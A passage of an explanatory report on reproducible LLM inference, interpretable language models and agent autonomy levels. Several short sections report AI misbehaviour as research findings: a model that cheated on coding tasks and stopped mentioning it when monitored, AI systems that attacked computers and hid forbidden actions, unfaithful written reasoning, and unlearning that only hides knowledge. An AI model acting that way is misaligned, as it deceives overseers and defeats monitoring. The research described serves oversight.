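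Developers also have their own reason to accept the loss of speed. In reinforcement learning, a model learns from scores on its own answers, and usually one program generates the answers while another updates the weights. If the two programs round numbers differently, the model is in effect learning from a slightly different model's answers. In one of Thinking Machines' training runs, the scores collapsed partway through without a mathematical correction. When both programs gave identical results to the last bit, training went smoothly without the correction. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a technical report from the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, describes batch-invariant kernels for both training and serving. The company calls the loss of speed minimal.

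### What rounding does to test scores

Yuan and colleagues measured how much numerical variation affects results that people rely on. They ran four models with greedy decoding on 12 setups, which combined two types of GPU, two GPU counts and three batch sizes. One test was AIME 2024, 30 problems from an American school mathematics contest. The table gives the standard deviation across the 12 setups. FP32 is a format that stores each number in 32 bits.

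| Model | Writes out long reasoning? | Accuracy in BF16 (percentage points) | Accuracy in FP32 | Answer length in BF16 (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Yes | 9.15 | 0 | 9,190 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Yes | 4.60 | 0 | 9,349 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | No | 1.71 | 0 | 211 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | No | 1.92 | 0 | 119 |

The paper's summary describes the largest effects as "up to 9% variation in accuracy" and a difference of 9,000 tokens in length. These figures are standard deviations, so some pairs of setups must have differed by more. But the test has only 30 problems, so a standard deviation of 9.15 points is less than three problems. On a larger set of mathematics problems, the same model's accuracy varied by only about one point, even though more than 90% of the answers differed somewhere between setups. Rounding therefore shifts an average much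 less than it shifts single answers.

None of these runs used deliberate randomness. When a researcher reports that a new method beats an old one by three points on a small test, the difference may come only from using a different graphics card.

In FP32, only 2.2% of the answers on the larger set differed, but the format doubles the memory and time a model needs. Yuan and colleagues therefore built LayerCast, which stores the weights in 16 bits and converts them to 32 bits for each calculation. It uses 34% less memory than full FP32 and keeps the share of differing answers below 3.4%. LayerCast makes rounding errors so small that they rarely change the outcome of a near tie, but the order of addition still changes, so it can't guarantee identical answers.

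### Cheaper ways to get the same answer

Batch-invariant kernels slow down every request in a batch, including those that don't need repeatable answers. Gond and colleagues measured this in SGLang, a widely used model server with a deterministic mode. With 11 ordinary requests, the server produced 931 tokens per second. When one of the 11 needed a repeatable answer, the whole batch had to use the slower kernels and output fell to about 415.

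Their own system, LLM-42, lets the server generate tokens at full speed and checks them afterwards. Suppose the server has one confirmed token and writes three more, A, B and C. A checking step then recalculates these positions in a batch of fixed shape, so its results are the same on every run. If the check also produces A, B and C, the server sends them to the user along with a fourth token from the check. If it produces A and then D, the server keeps A and D, discards B and C, and continues from D. The server also replaces its stored intermediate results with those from the check, since rounding differences in the old ones might affect later tokens. Every check yields at least one new token, so repeated mismatches can't stall the server.

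LLM-42 checks only requests that require repeatable output. In the test with 11 requests, it produced 911 tokens per second, about 2% fewer than the ordinary server. Even when every request needed checking, it recalculated at most 11% of the tokens in any of eight workloads.

Zhao and colleagues had less success with LLM-42. In their tests, it discarded 18% of the tokens it generated with an 8-billion-weight model and 45% with a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few specialised parts of the network. They suggest that in such a model a rounding difference can change which parts a token goes through, making the two calculations very different.

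CoRun, an alternative to batch-invariant kernels, keeps the ordinary fast kernels and makes every batch the same size. Most kernels treat all positions in a batch alike, so a request gets the same result in any position as long as the batch size doesn't change. While the server is generating answers, CoRun always runs a batch of 256. If 31 users are waiting, it fills the other 225 places with dummy entries. It processes each new prompt separately, because prompts vary too much in length to pad them all to one size. CoRun produced between 15% and 324% more tokens per second than the batch-invariant mode of vLLM, a common serving program. Padding is least efficient when the server has few requests. With a single user, padding to more than 64 places made CoRun slower than the batch-invariant kernels.

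To check repeatability, Zhao and colleagues ran 32 prompts on each of three large models, first one at a time and then together. The outputs matched, including the exact probabilities of the chosen tokens. These probabilities would normally reveal a rounding difference long before the text did, which makes the test useful even though each answer was at most eight tokens long and the Feynman answers first differed at token 103.

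BlockLock, a system by Qi and colleagues, fixes the shape of the calculation while still processing prompts in batches. It pads each prompt to a multiple of 64 tokens, so a prompt of 180 tokens gets 12 tokens of padding and fills a row of 192. The width of the row therefore doesn't depend on the longest prompt in the batch. The team ran the same requests ten times alongside different prompts and compared every pair of runs. The text was identical in 52.59% of pairs under ordinary batching and in all pairs under BlockLock. On eight standard tests, BlockLock added an average of less than 1% to the running time in one software framework and between 5% and 7% in vLLM.

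BlockLock's overhead is this low partly because it guarantees less. It keeps output repeatable when the other requests in the batch change, but only if their number stays the same, so an operator has to choose a batch size and keep to it. The padding can also slow it down considerably when prompts differ widely in length. In one group of code-editing requests, BlockLock took 43.5% longer than ordinary batching.

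All three teams tested under conditions that suited their own designs. Qi and colleagues report that their version of CoRun took more than three times as long as BlockLock, but they ran four requests at a time, and CoRun's designers intended it for hundreds. Making answers repeatable seems to slow models a good deal less than it did in the first experiment. The slowdown for a particular service depends on how busy the service is and how many of its users need repeatable answers.

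### A definition and a proof

A thousand identical answers don't guarantee that the next one will match. Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, set out to prove that a server is repeatable, and for that they needed an exact definition. Take any two runs of a server with the same model, hardware and software, and pick a request from each, r₁ and r₂, with the same prompt and the same starting state of the random number generator. Write view(r) for the sequence of logits and tokens that the server produces for request r. The server is deterministic if, in every such case,

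view(r₁) is a beginning of view(r₂), or view(r₂) is a beginning of view(r₁).

The two outputs must match bit for bit up to the end of the shorter one, but one run may stop earlier than the other. The definition doesn't require the answers to be right. Qin and colleagues point out that a server that always returned zeros would satisfy it.

The definition covers more than batch size. A server may process a long prompt in one piece or in several. It may calculate the logits for a token while generating a text or while processing the same text as part of a prompt. It may also reuse stored results from an earlier request that began with the same words. Qin and colleagues varied all of these in vLLM and SGLang. The next table shows how often the logits matched exactly for Gemma3-4B, a small Google model. FA3 and Triton are two versions of the attention software.

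| Server and mode | Different batches | Prompt in different pieces | Writing or rereading | Stored work reused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| vLLM, ordinary | 70 of 296 | 0 of 90 | 5 of 384 | 3 of 14 |
| vLLM, batch-invariant, FA3 | 193 of 296 | 0 of 90 | 5 of 384 | 11 of 14 |
| vLLM, batch-invariant, Triton | 242 of 296 | 0 of 90 | 192 of 384 | 13 of 14 |
| SGLang, deterministic, FA3 | 206 of 296 | 70 of 90 | 5 of 384 | 10 of 14 |
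| SGLang, deterministic, Triton | 256 of 296 | 70 of 90 | 3 of 384 | 9 of 14 |
| Vosti | 296 of 296 | 90 of 90 | 384 of 384 | 14 of 14 |

None of the four special modes was fully repeatable on Gemma, even when only the batch changed. On Llama 3.1 8B, three of the four matched in every comparison, so an operator who had tested only that model could easily have believed the problem was solved. Some of the failures on Gemma occurred because some of its layers use only a limited stretch of the preceding text. The way the FA3 software processes those layers depends on the longest text in the batch, so one user's long document can change the rounding in another user's answer.

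These comparisons are strict. Most differences in the last bits of a logit never change a word, and Qin and colleagues say the mismatches are not necessarily faults. But someone who has to reproduce an exact answer months later can't assume that a setting does what its name suggests.

Vosti uses one fixed kernel configuration for each operation, chosen before the server starts. It reuses stored work only after checking that the earlier text was the same, token for token. One part of the proof shows that the server always gives the kernels the same inputs for the same text, however it schedules its work. The other part shows that the kernels then perform the same operations in the same order. The server has about 14,000 lines of code. Its proof has about 65,000, and a computer can check it in under a minute. The proof assumes that some components work correctly, including the compiler, the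 GPU and the program that analyses the kernels.

In tests on seven models with up to 31 billion weights, Vosti's logits matched in all 5,488 comparisons. Vosti generated 1.36 to 3.19 times as many tokens per second as vLLM's batch-invariant modes but processed prompts more slowly. It was also slower overall than the ordinary modes of vLLM and SGLang, and than SGLang's deterministic modes, which don't meet the same standard.

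Vosti runs on a single GPU and doesn't support mixture-of-experts models, so the proof doesn't cover many of the largest systems. Experiments have covered some of them. The Feynman test used Qwen3-235B, a mixture-of-experts model, and CoRun's three models included Qwen3-235B and the larger DeepSeek-V3.

### Changes of hardware, software and model

The guarantees of LLM-42, CoRun, BlockLock and Vosti hold only for a fixed setup. The logits can change with a different type of GPU, software version or number format, or when the model is divided among a different number of GPUs.

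Getting identical results on different GPUs is difficult because the fastest circuits in NVIDIA's chips round in undocumented ways that differ between generations. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (Cooper, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) presents kernels that avoid those circuits. They use only standard arithmetic instructions, which give the same bits on every chip, and always add in the same order. Seven test multiplications gave identical results on three generations of GPU, while none of the seven matched on all three with LayerCast. Models also ran 1.17 to 3.1 times as fast with the new kernels as with LayerCast. The kernels cover the matrix multiplications that make up most of a model's work, but attention and some smaller operations could still differ from chip to chip.

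Cooper and colleagues also found a source of variation unrelated to arithmetic. The standard template for one Llama model inserts the current date into every prompt. When their tests ran past midnight, the prompts no longer matched, so up to 37.6% of the answers differed between GPUs that would otherwise have agreed.

A new version of a model has different weights, so no kernel can make it reproduce the old version's answers. Anyone who needs those answers has to keep the old weights and the software that ran them. Rebuilding the old weights from scratch is harder than keeping them. Hatta lists the requirements in *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), including the training data, the exact sequence of random numbers and the hardware. He considers the task difficult but not impossible, and mentions a method that reproduced seven smaller deep-learning models exactly.

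Work on repeatability is less advanced for image generators than for text models. *Reproducible by Seed?* (2026) finds that in text-to-image models, too, the result for a given seed can depend on the batch, and reports no known test of a comparable fix on them. Nothing in the arithmetic suggests that such a fix is impossible.

### What greedy decoding does to quality

Greedy decoding is the obvious way to get repeatable answers, but it can make them worse. The old complaint was that it produces dull, repetitive prose. A more serious problem is that newer models that reason at length before answering can get stuck in loops. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) gave several open reasoning models problems from AIME 2024 and 2025. They counted an answer as looping if it contained the same 30-token sequence at least 20 times.

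At temperature 0, a reasoning model from the Qwen family with 1.5 billion weights looped in 76% of its answers, and one with 32 billion weights looped in 37%. OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 30% of its answers, but QwQ-32B, the larger model whose answers it was trained on, looped in only 4%. Harder problems caused more loops. The loops largely disappeared at higher temperatures, which is why most companies that publish such models recommend a fairly high temperature.

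Pipis and colleagues explain one cause with a small maze. Five paths lead away from a junction, and one of them is right. In the training examples, the walker takes the right path 70% of the time and returns to the start 30% of the time. A model that can't distinguish the right path from the others divides the 70% evenly among the five, so each path gets 14% and going back gets 30%. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable move, so it goes back to the start each time it reaches the junction. Sampling takes one of the five paths 70% of the time.

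When they trained a small network on this maze, greedy decoding reached the goal in only 5.5% of trials, although choosing a path at random would succeed in 20%. The comparison with real models is loose, since a step in a mathematical argument is much harder to define than a turn in a maze. But the comparison fits one looping answer they examined closely, in which the small model kept restating a fact it had already established. The larger model, also using greedy decoding, made substantial progress when it took over just before the final loop.

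Raising the temperature reduces looping but doesn't remove its cause. In a version of the maze whose training examples included some wrong turns, sampling at temperature 1 reached the goal about 72% of the time, but took 67 steps on average where a perfect learner would need 25. Better training can remove the cause. In another version, any of the five paths might be right and the walker had to try them in turn. Greedy decoding kept returning to the same one or two paths and succeeded in 44% of trials. After the researchers changed the training examples to favour untried paths, it succeeded every time. Greedy decoding therefore does less harm when a model has learned its task well. All the real models in the study had 32 billion weights or fewer, and the far stronger models of late 2026 may loop much less.

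A seeded sampler is repeatable at any temperature, so users can get repeatable answers without accepting loops. If all requests on a busy server drew from one stream of random numbers, each user's draws would depend on what other requests the server was handling. SGLang therefore calculates the random numbers for each request from that request's own seed. It adds a separate random number to each token's logit and picks the token with the highest total. The random numbers follow the Gumbel distribution, so over many seeds each token is picked as often as its softmax probability predicts. A user who keeps one seed gets the same text each time, with the same average quality as ordinary sampling at that temperature.

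The logits must still be identical, because a rounding difference can change which token is selected, as in greedy decoding. A fixed seed therefore makes the output repeatable only on one of the deterministic servers. A user who dislikes the answer can try another seed. CoRun's repeatability test used a deterministic server with a temperature of 0.6 and the seed 42.

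## Experiments with models built to be interpretable

Anyone who needs reasons for a machine's decisions can either try to explain an opaque model after training or build an interpretable one instead. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin made the best-known case for interpretable models in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019). Rudin argued that an explanation of an opaque model must sometimes be wrong about it, because an explanation that always matched the model could replace it. One of her examples was COMPAS, a proprietary program that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. On records from one Florida county, a few short rules about age, sex and previous offences predicted new arrests about as accurately as COMPAS.

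Those rules show that a model can do that job without being opaque. Rudin's evidence was strongest for tables whose columns have a clear meaning, such as a person's age. An X-ray, by contrast, is a grid of pixels, and a rule about the brightness of one pixel means nothing to a doctor.

*Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh and colleagues, 2020) describes networks with a readable layer in the middle. The first part of one such network turns an X-ray of a knee into scores for named concepts, such as bone spurs, and the second part calculates the diagnosis from those scores alone. If the network reports bone spurs that a doctor doesn't see, the doctor can correct the score and the network will recalculate the diagnosis. But somebody has to label the concepts in the training images, and no fixed list covers everything an image contains. A score can also carry information beyond the concept it is named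 for, a fault known as concept leakage.

### How Steerling-8B divides its state

Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) apply the idea to text in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*. Their model, Steerling-8B, has 8 billion weights and comes from the company Guide Labs.

Just before a language model scores the possible tokens, its calculation so far is a long list of numbers, the hidden state. An ordinary model multiplies this list by a last set of weights to get the logits. Steerling first splits the hidden state into three parts:

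hidden state = labelled concepts + discovered concepts + remainder

The model has more than 33,000 labelled concepts, which are named topics, tones and other features of text. It has about three times as many discovered concepts, which have no names because the training process found them without labels. The remainder is whatever the concepts leave out. At any position in the text, the finished model uses at most 32 labelled and 128 discovered concepts.

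Each concept has an activation between 0 and 1, which measures how strongly it is present, and a fixed direction, a list of numbers that raises the scores of some tokens and lowers those of others. Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo (2025), in *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters*, give the formula for its effect on one token:

contribution = activation × fit between the concept's direction and the token

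In a made-up example, the text so far is "The judge returned to the" and the next token might be "court".

| Part of the state | Activation | Fit with "court" | Contribution to the logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled: legal proceedings | 0.9 | 4.0 | 3.6 |
| Labelled: sport | 0.2 | 1.5 | 0.3 |
| Labelled: cookery | 0.1 | −1.0 | −0.1 |
| Discovered concept 1 | 0.8 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| Discovered concept 2 | 0.5 | −0.4 | −0.2 |
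| Remainder | | | 0.6 |
| Total | | | 5.4 |

Deleting "legal proceedings" from this sum lowers the logit by exactly 3.6, to 1.8. Post-hoc interpretation of an ordinary model can usually only estimate such an effect. The proofs that no short explanation can be right about a whole complex system don't rule out this explanation, because it covers only one token at a time.

However, the three parts always add up exactly because the remainder is defined as the hidden state minus the concepts. They would do so even if the concept directions were random, though the remainder would be larger. The important measure is how much of the score comes from the concepts. In Steerling, after its last stage of training, the labelled and discovered concepts together account for 89.3% on average. In the example, they account for 4.8 of 5.4, or 89%, but the labelled concepts alone account for only 70%. The company's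 89.3% figure combines the two kinds, although people can read only the labelled concepts.

Even a small remainder can decide which token scores highest. Suppose "bench" gets 5.0 from the concepts and 0.2 from the remainder, for a total of 5.2, while "court" gets 4.8 from the concepts. If the remainder adds more than 0.4 to "court", then "court" scores higher, and anyone who reads only the concepts would explain the choice wrongly.

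The design that Ismail and colleagues described in 2025 had no remainder, so every prediction had to pass through the concepts. Madsen and colleagues tested a design without a remainder again in a smaller model, but decided to keep the remainder because the model lost too much capability without it. They randomly drop it during training to reduce the model's reliance on it. A strict bottleneck therefore seems to reduce capability noticeably more than the version they scaled up.

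### Where the concepts get their names

People can't label a trillion tokens by hand, so Guide Labs built a labelling system called Atlas. An existing language model read 44 million short passages and wrote about 500 million tags for them. Atlas grouped similar tags into concepts, and a language model named each group. The company then trained a smaller program to label the rest of the training text.

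A label records that a concept occurs in a passage but not where. During training, the software therefore combines the concept's activations at all the tokens into a probability that it occurs at least once. If a concept has an activation of 0.5 at one token, 0.6 at another and 0 everywhere else, the combined probability is 1 − (0.5 × 0.4), or 0.8. Training pushes this probability towards 1 if the passage has the label and towards 0 if it doesn't.

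A language model can make up a plausible name for a meaningless group of tags, so Madsen and colleagues tested the names on people. For each of 100 concepts, volunteers saw only a list of words unusually common in passages labelled with that concept. The volunteers found a recognisable concept in 55% of cases, called 27% borderline and rejected 17% as incoherent. In a second round, eight people rated from 1 to 5 how well several names fitted each word list, without knowing where the names came from.

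| Source of the name | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Atlas | 3.98 |
| Another volunteer | 3.50 |
| A different concept with a similar name | 2.72 |
| A neighbouring concept in the classification | 2.08 |

The Atlas names did well, but the second round covered only 34 of the 33,000 concepts. It also tested whether the names fit the training text, not whether Steerling's internal activations mean what the names suggest. To check the activations, the company took a random sample of concepts and asked a language model to rate how well each one's name and description matched the tokens that the concept promotes most. The average rating was 3.81 out of 5, which is encouraging, but a concept could promote the right words and still leak other information. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a "sports" concept that also carries hidden information about gender.

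### What the concept module costs

To measure the downside of interpretability, Madsen and colleagues trained many smaller models with and without the concept module, with up to a thousandfold differences in computation. Some were ordinary models that predict the next token. Others were diffusion models, as Steerling is. Diffusion models learn to fill in blanked-out tokens and can write several at a time.

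The experiments measured loss, which is how badly a model predicts text. According to the fitted curves, a thousandfold increase in computation cuts the loss of ordinary models by about 34% without concepts and 38% with them. For diffusion models, the figures are 31% without concepts and 39% with them. The models with concepts start out slightly worse, but the curves imply that they catch up as they grow.

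Guide Labs' own short account, *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), instead describes parallel lines with a small constant gap. Neither description is safe to extend to much larger models. Every model with the concept module had the same huge library of concepts, so the module made up about 89% of the weights in a network of 10 million but only 4% in Steerling. Madsen and colleagues acknowledge that this handicapped the smallest models and made the benefit of growth look larger than it is. Taken literally, the fits predict that with unlimited training an ordinary model with concepts would reach a loss of 1.19, far lower than the 1.86 for one without them. It is hard to believe that a constraint would help that much. The experiment does show that the penalty did not grow within the range tested, which counts against the common assumption that interpretability must reduce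 performance more as models improve.

Guide Labs also compared Steerling with other open models of similar size on seven standard tests of knowledge, common sense and mathematics.

| Model | Training computation (Steerling = 1) | Average score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 1 | 51.6 |
| LLaMA2 7B | about 2 | 48.2 |
| DeepSeek 7B | about 2 | 49.3 |
| LLaDA 8B | about 2 | 61.8 |
| OLMo 2 7B | about 4 | 67.3 |
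| Gemma 1 7B | about 5 | 60.4 |
| LLaMA3 8B | about 16 | 60.0 |

The company says that Steerling comes within about 10% of these models on average and beats those with comparable training budgets. The first claim is fair, since the other models average 57.8. The second is true of LLaMA2 and DeepSeek but not of LLaDA, which is also a diffusion model, had about the same budget as those two, and scored ten points higher than Steerling.

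The gap was wider after instruction tuning, the stage that trains a model to answer requests. On a partly different set of six tests, Steerling averaged 33.6%, about a quarter lower than the 45.4% average of five of the same comparison models. Before instruction tuning, its average had been only 10% lower than theirs.

It is unclear how much of this gap is due to the concepts. Madsen and colleagues attribute some of Steerling's weaknesses to mistakes in training. They blanked out too much of the text for a long stretch, which lowered the model's score on a test of general knowledge by about a quarter from its best, and they included little mathematics or code. Further training repaired part of the damage. Training a model of the same size on the same text without the concept module would give a much better estimate of how much the module reduces performance. Even if Steerling matched these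 rivals, it would still be far behind the leading models of late 2026.

### What the concepts leave unexplained

Madsen and colleagues say they don't claim that people can understand the whole model. About 96% of Steerling's weights are outside the concept module. Most of those belong to the network that determines which concepts to activate, and that network is as hard to interpret as any other.

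This limits how well the concepts can explain a decision. Suppose a bank used such a model to assess loans, and it produced the word "declined". The most active concepts might be consumer credit and formal tone. Both would be accurate, but they would probably have been just as active if the model had written "approved". Most labels in the current library describe what a passage is about, and that seldom explains why the model made one decision rather than another.

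Steerling has two other features that may help here. One estimates how much each word of the prompt affected the output by comparing the word with a blank, so it could show that the applicant's income mattered more than her address. Ordinary models have rarely seen blanks, but diffusion models like Steerling fill them in throughout training, so the comparison makes more sense for Steerling. However, the method moves from the blank to the word in small steps, and Steerling never saw the in-between stages during training, so the scores may be less reliable than Madsen and colleagues suggest. The other feature finds training passages that resemble the output, though Madsen and colleagues note that a resemblance doesn't show that a passage influenced the output.

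*Steerling-8B*, a sceptical forum post, warns that training a model to match labels could make it look interpretable even if the concepts had no effect on its decisions. The concepts do affect the last step, because each one's contribution is part of the logit. The objection is stronger for earlier steps. The network might select the word "court" first and activate "legal proceedings" as a result, so that the concept describes the decision but didn't cause it.

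Researchers can test this by changing a concept earlier in the network and checking whether the text changes. Madsen and colleagues did this for 72 randomly chosen concepts, and a language model rated the results from 0 to 2. Pushing the network towards a concept scored an average of 1.07 for its presence in the text, compared with 0.91 for asking for it in the prompt. But the quality of the writing was lower, at 0.97 compared with 1.59 for the prompt. About a third of the concepts never became active, however strongly the researchers pushed the network towards them.

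The researchers then trained the model to respond to such changes, and the scores rose to 1.25 for presence and 1.06 for quality. This training makes the concepts more useful as controls, but the higher scores are weaker evidence that the concepts were already guiding the model's answers, because the researchers had trained in the response they were testing for.

Guide Labs' *Alignment Without Retraining* (2026) reports that the share of harmful answers to a set of dangerous requests fell from 80% to 29% when the company suppressed some concepts in the model or copied in the pattern of activations that goes with a refusal. The second technique would produce refusals whatever had caused the harmful answers, so the result doesn't show that the company had found the cause. Guide Labs says it has only begun to test how reliable the approach is.

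All of these measurements come from Guide Labs, the company that built the model. It has released the weights, so outsiders could set the remainder to zero, ask the same questions and count how many answers change.

### Networks with very few connections

OpenAI researchers tried to make a model's calculations readable. In *Weight-Sparse Transformers Have Interpretable Circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small language models in which nearly all the weights had to be zero, so each neuron, a unit that calculates a single number, could connect to only a few others.

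In one test task, the model had to close a string in Python code with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it, single or double. The researchers removed every part of the network that the task didn't need, which left a network small enough to follow from start to finish. One neuron responds to any quotation mark, and another distinguishes single marks from double ones. A later step copies the type of the opening mark to the end of the string. Across the tasks, the remaining network was about 16 times smaller than the one left after the same process in ordinary models with a similar loss.

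This explains more than Steerling's concepts do, because it covers how the model reached its answer. But the researchers estimate that such a model needs a hundred to a thousand times the computation of an ordinary model with the same ability, and they had trouble keeping larger networks readable. Matching quotation marks is also an unusually well-defined task. Together, the two designs suggest that opacity is partly avoidable, because naming what a model's last step contains takes fairly little extra computation, but making the whole calculation readable is so far practical only in small models.

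### Reasoning that people can read

Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer, but this text does not always faithfully explain how they reached the answer. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin and colleagues (2023) gave models multiple-choice examples in which the right answer was always A. The models then tended to choose A on new questions, and their written explanations rarely mentioned the pattern.

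Written reasoning can still reveal a lot, because a model uses it as working memory. If a problem takes more steps than the network can do in one pass, the model has to write down some intermediate results and read them back. How useful this text is to a human reader depends partly on training. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Baker and colleagues at OpenAI studied a model that cheated on programming tasks and often wrote in its reasoning that it would. When they penalised those statements, the model kept cheating but largely stopped mentioning it. Developers can avoid this particular loss by not rewarding or penalising the content of the reasoning. The experiment is also a good reason to take the forum post's worry about Steerling seriously, since training on the readable part of a system can change that part without changing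 the system's behaviour.

Models' reasoning may also become less readable as they become more capable. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has found the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra less useful for monitoring than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. These two examples suggest that developers will have to work to keep reasoning readable, though they don't prove that the decline is unavoidable.

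### How readable ordinary networks are

The case for building interpretable models depends on how opaque ordinary models are, and in late 2026 several researchers argued that the field had overestimated their opacity. For years, many believed that single neurons were nearly useless for understanding a network because so many respond to unrelated things. A well-known example is a neuron in an image model that responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was superposition, the theory that a network with more concepts than neurons stores unrelated concepts in overlapping sets of neurons. Researchers therefore trained additional models to separate the concepts.

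In the essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata argues that this was largely a misreading. Cammarata works at the interpretability company Goodfire and helped discover some of the original examples. According to *Media Monitor*'s (2026) summary of an MIT Technology Review article, he now thinks the cat-and-car neuron detects a V shape that cats and cars share. Other neurons develop new functions from old ones. In a language model, one neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself".

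Cammarata's most relevant result comes from retraining InceptionV1, the image model, in which almost none of the last layer's neurons made sense to people. He kept the size and training data the same but used later improvements to the architecture, which other engineers had designed to help deep networks learn rather than to make them interpretable. By his count, 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer were then easy to interpret. If so, the layer's opacity was an unintended effect of the original architecture.

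Cammarata counts the positive and negative activations of each neuron in the language model Qwen3-32B separately. He estimates that about 90% of these have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. In 2023, a project he had started at OpenAI could interpret only 1.7% of neurons by its most generous measure. He warns against relying too much on the new figures, because they depend on how many weak activations to count and on what qualifies as one job.

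*Media Monitor* quotes two of his critics. Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center says that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models. Hilton's figure and Cammarata's 90% could both be about right, because recognising what a neuron responds to is much easier than explaining how thousands of neurons together produce an answer.

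Cammarata and his colleagues have since published more detailed evidence in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal et al., 2026). They found that switching off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in one model raised its loss by only 2.9%. They also had AI agents write a short description of what each neuron does. From the description alone, another model could tell with 95% accuracy whether a passage would activate the neuron, but the other passages were random text, which is usually easy to rule out. A harder test was to predict the neuron's activation token by token. Replacing a strongly active neuron with these predictions repaired 73% of the repairable damage from removing it.

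The remaining 7.8% is still a lot to read. In this model it amounts to 320 neurons per layer for each token, so a 40-layer network would use 12,800 per token. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the measurement on 23 open models, allowing the same 2.9% rise in loss. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. From the smallest to the largest model in Google's Gemma 3 family, for example, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the number of neurons needed for each token rose about twentyfold. Explaining any one output may therefore get harder as models grow, even if each neuron stays readable.

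Researchers at Anthropic reached a similar view of single neurons independently of Goodfire. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, examined what each neuron adds to the output as well as what activates it. One neuron in an 8-billion-weight Llama model is active for both a question about password-cracking software and one about the Bible. In both cases it makes the token "John" more likely, for the program John the Ripper in the first and the author of the fourth Gospel in the second. A list of the texts that activate the neuron would look random, but its effect is easy to describe. In the sampled cases, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

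Shone and Dunlap also confirm an old difficulty, which is that facts are spread out. Making a model get one fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. These neurons mostly represent related concepts, so someone with enough time could read them. That is much better than a network no one could read, but the path from input to output is still longer than in a decision tree.

### Why a full account has been put off

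Two teams that tried to explain whole networks now give that goal a lower priority. Lindsey writes that Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed to break models down into readable components and describe how they work together. A complete account has proved difficult, and the team now favours work that could improve safety within about 18 months. Google DeepMind's team, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, announced a similar change in December 2025.

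These decisions are some evidence that a full account can't be given for now, since both teams had strong reasons to want one. They are weak evidence that it is impossible, because Lindsey explains the decision partly by saying that other work has become more urgent. AI systems, including Claude, have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators need to find out why. Explaining one such incident is a much smaller task than explaining the whole model.

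Partial interpretability methods are already useful. Anthropic's team has had more success with tools that translate a model's internal activity into ordinary language. The company uses monitors based on these tools, but the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that selected neurons detect harmful text better than a keyword search does, but usually less well than a classifier trained on labelled examples. They also examined models whose developers had tried to make them forget dangerous knowledge about hacking. Most of the unlearning methods they tested seemed only to hide the knowledge, and the neurons helped to show how it was hidden.

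## Experiments with agents whose tools and permissions are limited

Developers can test whether autonomy is avoidable without training a new model. They can run the same weights with more or fewer tools and change when the software stops to ask a person. Sytsma's economic model left out capable systems that need approval before they act, but engineers have built small versions of such systems and counted how many tasks they finish.

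### One research request at five levels

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* describes an agent that can browse the web, run code and write documents on a user's computer. The user asks for help understanding how generative AI has affected the American economy since ChatGPT came out in 2022. The model, tools and request are the same at all five levels of autonomy, and only the user's role changes.

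| Level | User's role | What the agent does | What the user does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Suggests search terms, summarises reports on request and completes lines of code | Plans the research and carries it out |
| 2 | Collaborator | Drafts a plan, then reads and summarises reports | Edits the plan, forms hypotheses, analyses the data and can take over at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | Leads the planning and the work, but asks which topics to pursue | Comments and requests changes, without editing the work directly |
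| 4 | Approver | Does the work, stopping only at obstacles and at actions the user listed in advance | Supplies passwords and says yes or no |
| 5 | Observer | Does everything and finds its own way past obstacles | Reads a log and can switch the agent off |

Suppose an important article is behind a paywall. At level 1, the user finds the paywall while searching. At level 2, the agent reports it and the user decides whether to get the article or skip it. A level 4 agent asks for a password and ignores the article if it doesn't get one, while a level 5 agent looks for another route or changes its plan. Levels 3 and 4 differ mainly in how open the agent's questions are. Before writing the final report, a level 3 agent may ask what the user wants the report to be like. A level 4 agent has already chosen a casual document with bullet points and asks the user only to confirm this.

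These are imagined cases rather than experiments, but none would be hard to build, because each level needs only a different rule for when the loop pauses and what the user can change.

The paper also proposes a way to measure an agent's level of autonomy. Testers first run the agent without help, then add help in stages until it succeeds often enough. This test mostly measures how much help the agent needs, which fits poorly with the paper's view that autonomy is a design decision. If a developer sets a very capable agent to ask before acting, the test rates it correctly only if the agent stops when nobody answers.

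### Ability, permission and reach

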